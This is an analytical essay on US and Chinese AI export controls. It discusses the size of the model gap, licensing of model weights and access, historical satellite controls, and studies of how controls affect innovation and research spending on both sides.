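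*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A three-month delay, about what Z.AI's source expected, would widen CAISI's six-month gap to nine months. CNBC also reported that the gap could widen through 2027, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told Tao that the gap could last for quite some time, but that China could equal or beat the United States in making useful models cheap.

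The nine-month gap is still a forecast, and it would not be a record, because Epoch AI has measured gaps of up to 14 months since 2023. Large models often come out late for ordinary technical reasons. Z.AI also partly made up for the delay with GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### Licences for weights and for access

The United States first tried to control model weights in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. It exempted any model whose weights were already public, and any closed model weaker than the best public one. Each strong open-weight release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have reduced the number of models the rule covered.

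The threshold was also flawed because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which would have put it below the threshold. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, which would have put it above, although GPT-5 scored higher. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, before its repeal in November 2026.

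In June 2026 the government tried to control access instead, through its directive requiring licences for foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and apparently arose from worries about hacking. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning. A ban on access blocks distillation, which a rule on weights does not, but the developer also loses its foreign customers.

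On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

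The exemption in the draft rules doesn't clearly cover unreleased models, so the rules could let Beijing decide which future models Chinese companies publish. The draft also leaves foreigners free to distil Chinese models.

### What open-weight release gives away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up any lead that model gave it over rivals with enough chips to run it, but how much a rival gains depends on the models it already has. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150, a difference of about nine months at the usual pace of progress. The Chinese company Alibaba had already published a model that scored 145. OpenAI's release therefore can't have improved the best Chinese models by much, although engineers may have learned something from the model's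 design.

Chinese companies publish models much closer to their best. This narrows the American lead over other countries, where companies can now run a model that is only months behind, but it doesn't shorten the lead over China itself. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on China. The dependence is weaker than with rented access, because users who have the weights can keep running the model whatever Beijing decides. They still rely on China for the next version.

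### How much of the gap the controls explain

Controls on models have added almost nothing to the American lead, because the government withdrew the rule on weights before enforcing it and the June directive disrupted access only to particular models. Any added time must come mainly from the controls on chips. If Chinese companies would have caught up without the chip controls but not moved ahead, those controls account for at most the full gap of four to eight months.

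The history of the gap suggests a smaller share. SCSP puts the gap at about 26 points on Epoch's index in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. It narrowed sharply while the United States tightened its chip controls, so something else must have outweighed their effect. Better methods, distillation and foreign chips are likely explanations. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's technical report doesn't mention which chips it used, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot expects that losing its rented chips would double the time between its releases, which is some of the most direct evidence that computing power now limits Chinese developers.

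### What a lead of a few months is worth

According to scaling01, the length of the programming tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long (2^1.5), and one with a nine-month lead can handle tasks 4.8 times as long (2^2.25). Whether such an advantage could decide the competition permanently depends mainly on what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI.

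Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and its allies in Washington think that AI systems may soon build their successors without human help, and that the United States has only a short time before then to use its lead in chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see this as another step in AI's ordinary development, and argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner.

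The first camp argues that a lead of the same length becomes a larger gap in ability when AI speeds up research. Suppose AI research becomes five times as fast once models pass a certain level, and the follower reaches that level six months after the leader. In those six months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty months, so the gap in ability grows fivefold even though the follower is still only six months behind. During that time the leader might develop cyber weapons or defences that the follower can't match, and use them to protect its position.

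If the change is gradual, the same lead matters much less. If AI makes research one and a half times as fast, the leader makes nine months of ordinary progress in six months, and the follower soon gets the same acceleration. Rhodium points out that companies have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently, so AI's contribution to research is already growing gradually. Experiments also take computing power and time, so a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips have to wait for results. This limit would slow China too, probably more, because it has fewer chips.

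A leader with a much better model has to decide whether to sell it. Selling it would fund more chips but let imitators start learning from it. Keeping it secret protects the lead only as long as nobody steals the weights.

The lead matters even to people who want AI development to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed speed limits on the most advanced systems, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company wants tighter export controls because distillation lets Chinese rivals close the gap quickly. The two proposals depend on each other, since a country six months ahead can pause for only about six months before a rival with its own chips, data and methods catches up. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, as Nvidia would from selling China more chips.

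## What controls do to innovation on both sides

Export controls can change how fast both countries develop new technology. Companies in the controlling country lose sales that would have paid for research, and foreign competitors may pick up those sales. Companies in the target country have to find or develop replacements, which costs them money now but may make them more capable later. If the leader slows down or the follower speeds up, the control extends the lead by less time than it otherwise would.

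### Communications satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American manufacturers launched some of their communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, engineers from Hughes and Loral helped investigate, which raised fears that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved these satellites and their parts to the Munitions List, effective March 1999.

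The change affected sales to allies as well as to China. An American manufacturer now needed State Department approval before discussing technical details with a European customer. A foreign satellite that contained controlled American parts needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket. Buyers who wanted a quick contract or a Chinese launch had a reason to order elsewhere.

The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008, according to widely quoted industry figures. Other counts show a fall from about two-thirds to about two-fifths. From 2004, the European Space Agency paid for European substitutes for American components. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them, including ChinaSat 6B in 2007. But avoiding those parts proved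 difficult. Some of the satellites did contain them, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line in 2013.

There is disagreement over how much of the lost share the rules caused. Customers buy only about twenty large communications satellites in a typical year, so one order moves the share by about five percentage points. The starting figure was probably unusually high, because American companies had just built most of two large constellations, Iridium and Globalstar. European competitors were also improving. Loral won many orders in the years before 2014, while the rules still applied.

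The American rules did matter to customers, though, or nobody would have designed a satellite to avoid them. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies blamed export controls for $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012. The upper figure is half a billion dollars a year, roughly the price of two or three large satellites, or 10 to 15 percent of a year's orders. If losses were similar in the previous decade, the rules would account for less than half of the 33-point fall. This estimate includes lost sales of other space products but leaves out customers who never asked for a quote.

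In 2014 the US government returned most communications satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules but kept the ban on exports to China. Most of the commercial damage had come from restricting sales to friendly countries, where the rules protected little. The later chip controls concentrate on China, so the satellite case probably overstates their cost to American companies.

### Projections of lost research

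Chip companies pay for research largely out of sales, so losing a large market could slow the leader down. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that American companies learn from Chinese customers and competitors, and that leaving China would give Chinese firms more scale.

The think tank has also estimated the cost. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, models what would happen if American companies lost all their chip sales in China. They supplied half of the $151 billion worth of chips that China bought in 2024, or about $77 billion, and spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. The loss of research would therefore be

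$77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion

a year, or 24 percent of what they spent in 2024. This is a projection for an event that has not happened. Real controls cover only some chips, and Long's mildest case, in which American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales, reduces research by only 2.4 percent.

The model also estimates how long a complete break would delay research spending. American companies' spending would fall from $56 billion in 2024 to $43 billion after the break, then recover to $57 billion five years later and $78 billion after ten. Without the break, it would pass $78 billion after six or seven years. A delay in spending doesn't necessarily delay the technology by the same amount, because companies would presumably cancel their least promising projects first.

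The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that companies always spend the same share of revenue on research. Long considers this cautious because companies often cut the share when sales fall, but a company with strong competitors might raise it. The second is that American companies find no other buyers for the chips they would have sold to China. That may be right for ordinary chips, but AI chips are in such short supply that other customers would take most of them.

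The model also divides the lost sales among foreign companies according to their current market shares. Chinese companies therefore gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean ones gain $21 billion. Chinese companies would probably gain more, because Beijing favours domestic suppliers.

### What happened to American companies

Actual research budgets show no such decline. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the thirty companies that made up a leading index of chip shares in September 2024. It used their statements to investors to decide which of them the controls had affected, and compared their research spending in the two years before and after each control:

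| Control | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's addition to the Entity List, May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

Patent filings rose by 21 percent among companies affected by the Huawei listing and by 12 percent among unaffected companies. Patent offices publish applications only after eighteen months, so there was no comparable figure for the 2022 rules.

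The controls almost certainly did not cause the 68 percent increase. They covered the chips and tools that AI developers needed most, so the affected companies also gained the most from the AI boom. The 2024 index also includes only companies that had done well enough to qualify. The comparison is good evidence that these companies did not cut research, but it can't show whether they would have increased research more with full access to China.

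*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes the most important example, Nvidia, which expected the restrictions on its H20 chip to reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. At the industry's average rate of research spending, $8 billion of sales would fund $1.4 billion of research. But Nvidia still forecast about $45 billion of sales for that quarter, so it had plenty of money left for research.

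Controls have done clearer damage to the wider group of American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, covers 156 suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS placed on its restricted lists between 2010 and 2022. After each announcement, the supplier's shares fell an average of 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. The lost market value was $857 million per company, or about $130 billion in total.

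Over the next three years, affected suppliers had 8.6 percent lower revenue and 6.6 percent fewer employees than similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. They found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

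These estimates may be slightly too high. Where BIS listed the same customer several times, Crosignani and colleagues kept the case only if the first listing had caused the largest fall in the supplier's shares. This removed 17 cases, but including them gave similar, less precise results. The main analysis doesn't contradict CSIS, because it leaves out research spending, which a supplier can maintain even while losing sales and staff.

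Some evidence suggests that export controls harm innovation itself. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster by the economists Laura Liu, Hongxun Ruan and Yijing Zheng, reports weaker innovation among 160 American suppliers to listed Chinese firms. One of its measures is the market value of patents, which the economists infer from share prices. A supplier whose shares fall because it lost a customer might therefore seem to have produced worse patents, even if its engineers are as inventive as before.

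Companies in third countries gained sales. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, analysed monthly exports of 32 types of chip-related product from 2017 to August 2024. American controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan.

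European and Japanese equipment sales to China resemble the way CoCom members undercut one another, but American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so these sales seem to have mostly added to American ones rather than replaced them. Chinese fabs were stockpiling equipment, which gives foreign toolmakers more money for research only as long as the stockpiling continues.

### Research and patents in restricted Chinese firms

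The most careful evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from a study of an older rule. In 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain civilian products if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported products only in the 18 dropped categories.

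Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90 percent and total imports of them fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. By 2013 the affected companies had increased research spending by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent compared with the others. They patented more in both the controlled fields and unrelated ones, but their sales were 3.4 percent lower.

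The Chinese companies that supplied them with similar products responded even more strongly in percentage terms. Their patent applications in the controlled fields rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company each year, or one for every fourteen companies. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, which would omit companies that had tried to replace American products and failed by then. This probably makes the response look stronger than it was.

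The main comparison is imperfect too. BIS dropped the 18 categories because they mattered less to the military, were easier to get elsewhere or made up a different share of American exports. The Chinese government may have given more support to the militarily important industries for reasons unrelated to the controls. When the researchers matched companies more closely by size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

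Researchers disagree about how the Entity List affected patents. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds that listing increased patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, finds that listing reduced the number and quality of patents. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines finances instead. All three studies compare restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, before and after the restriction.

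| Study | Restricted companies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | importers of products controlled in 2007, data to 2013 | research +49%, patents +41%, sales −3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | stock-exchange companies on the Entity List, 2017–2022 | more patents and research |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 companies on the Entity List, 2006–2021 | fewer and less-cited patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List, 2012–2024 | revenue −58%, staff −33%, assets −36% |

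Lost collaboration with American inventors plausibly explains the World Bank result. The entire decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with these inventors, and such collaborations became rarer after listing. A ban on a product gives a company a reason to invent a replacement, but a listing can also cut it off from the people who were helping it invent. Companies that already had many patents lost less, which is consistent with absorptive capacity protecting a firm.

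Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) find that technological separation from the United States leads Chinese companies to patent more but earn less, which they call "reinventing the wheel". A company that spends 49 percent more on research to reproduce a part it used to buy becomes more independent but no closer to the frontier. Patent counts are a poor measure of progress toward the frontier because a patent for a domestic copy counts the same as one for a real advance.

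The large fall in revenue that Albertson and colleagues report did not make the companies significantly less solvent, so most will probably survive. Some may also have moved business to new affiliates, which the data would not show. The average company in the sample had only about 640 employees before it was listed, so the result is weak evidence about giants such as Huawei, which matter most to the lead in chips. Huawei's annual reports show revenue of about 860 billion yuan in both 2019 and 2024, while its research spending rose from 132 billion to 180 billion.

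The studies agree most about suppliers. Cao and colleagues find that patents rose modestly in the fields whose inventions the restricted fields use, and fell in the fields that build on the restricted ones. Han and colleagues report the same pattern and find that suppliers became more productive and more original. A likely reason for the suppliers' gains is that restricted Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Crosignani and colleagues find that they did this so fully that their total number of suppliers barely changed.

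### Guaranteed customers and older Chinese policies

Opponents argue that strict export controls give Chinese suppliers customers they couldn't win in open competition. Nvidia says that programmers who can't get its AI chips have to write software for Huawei's, which makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next customer and eventually easier to sell abroad. The head of the British chip designer Arm sided with Nvidia in 2025, warning that export limits force "other ecosystems to grow up". Both companies would profit from looser rules, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

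Liu and colleagues mention two historical examples that offer some support for the idea that cutting off supply spurs innovation in the places that lose it. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British yarn out of France, and French firms took up mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on where industry developed. In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, and industries that depended on them found new sources and innovated to need less of them. But the French knew the basic method of mechanised spinning, and rare earths could be mined outside China. An EUV mirror is far harder for a Chinese firm to build than a spinning machine was for a French mill owner.

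The other side points out that China wanted to replace foreign technology long before the chip controls. A 2006 national plan aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less by 2020. In 2014, the government adopted a national chip plan and created its main chip fund. *Made in China 2025*, published in 2015, set a target of 70 percent domestic content for core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products.

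Older types of chip show what these policies could achieve with little help from controls. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese capacity for such chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half of the world total. The controls never targeted these chips, but they may still have affected the market, because some Chinese buyers have switched to domestic chips as insurance against future controls.

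Lithography is the best example for Nvidia's side, since Chinese fabs showed little interest in SMEE's machines until they feared losing ASML's. Etching tools are a weaker example because Chinese firms were already improving before 2022, though their sales grew much faster afterwards. Government money and guaranteed customers seem to work best together, and controls mainly supplied the customers. Beijing could have done this itself by requiring fabs to buy domestic tools, as it now does, but that would have been expensive for its chipmakers while foreign machines were freely available.

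Market shares are weak evidence in this dispute because a control can raise the domestic share without any domestic growth. Suppose Chinese firms sell 20 chips and foreign firms sell 80. If a control reduces foreign sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20 to 50 percent although Chinese firms still sell 20 chips. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but that share does not by itself show that they will produce more. Huawei's output has grown, but its growth has to be measured by the number and quality of its chips.

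Even if a control speeds up the rival, it can still preserve the lead for a long time. If the control first sets the rival back by *s* years and then speeds up its progress by a fraction *p*, the rival makes up the lost time after *s* / *p* years. A three-year setback takes thirty years to make up if the rival becomes 10 percent faster, and six years if it becomes 50 percent faster. If the control also slows the leader by 5 percent, a rival that is 10 percent faster makes up the three years in twenty.

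The 49 percent rise in research spending after 2007 is a poor match for the six-year case, because progress seldom rises in proportion to spending and much of the extra money went into replacing imports. Controls are therefore more likely to backfire when the initial setback is small, as it was for DUV machines, than when it exceeds ten years, as it probably does for EUV.

### When a stricter control might deny less

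*Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which Ansari discusses, uses game theory to argue that very strict controls can backfire. Game theory studies decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Here, a government decides how much to withhold, and the rival decides whether to keep buying what it can or build its own industry.

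A simple example with invented numbers shows how strictness can backfire. Suppose that full access to a foreign product is worth $20 billion a year to the rival, which plans ten years ahead. Building its own industry would cost $60 billion and take four years, leaving six years to benefit. Under a total ban, the new industry would be worth 6 × $20 billion = $120 billion, so the rival builds it. If the control withholds only 45 percent of the supply, the industry would replace just that part, worth $54 billion. That is less than the $60 billion cost, so the rival keeps buying the foreign product instead.

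The partial control then denies the rival 45 percent of its supply for ten years, the equivalent of four and a half years' supply. The total ban denies it everything, but only for four years. The stricter control has denied less. This result depends on how long the rival needs to build the industry and on whether it would have built one anyway:

| Rival's situation | Supply denied if 45% is withheld | Supply denied under a total ban |
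|---|---|---|
| Four years to build; builds only if it pays | 4.5 years' worth | 4 years' worth |
| Eight years to build; builds only if it pays | 4.5 years' worth | 10 years' worth |
| Four years to build; builds in any case | 1.8 years' worth | 4 years' worth |

In the second row, even a total ban leaves the rival only two years to benefit from the new industry. Those years are worth $40 billion, less than the industry costs to build, so the rival never builds it. A strict control can therefore be justified for a technology that is very hard to copy, even when it isn't for one that is easy to copy. The example assumes that the rival's product would be as good as the foreign one. If it is a generation behind, the industry is worth less to the rival, and a strict ban is less likely to backfire.

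The third row fits China better than the first, given its policies since 2006. A government that wants independence for its own sake will pursue it even before a control makes it profitable. A partial control then mainly gives the rival access to foreign products while it builds its own. Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia chips are further evidence that China wants independence for its own sake, since a country that only compared costs would have bought as many as Washington allowed.

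Nvidia could reply that the third row wrongly assumes the same building time in both columns. Domestic suppliers have fewer customers and learn more slowly if foreign products remain on sale. But the partial control would have to lengthen the building time from four years to almost nine (4 / 0.45 = 8.9) to deny as much as the total ban. That is conceivable for lithography machines, because Chinese fabs avoided Chinese-made ones for years. It is less likely for AI chips, because the Chinese government can order companies to buy domestic ones.

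The building time also depends on what the controlling government withholds. A ban on finished chips leaves Chinese chipmakers free to expand, while a ban on chipmaking machines, parts and servicing slows them down. Selling more chips while withholding more machines would therefore be consistent in theory, but the chips sold would immediately add to China's computing power.

The example also assumes that the rival expects the control to stay as it is. A company that expects a partial control to become a total ban has the same reason to develop its own technology as one that already faces the ban. The US government has changed its rules on Nvidia's chips so often that a Chinese company that can buy H200s today has good reason to keep developing its own chips.
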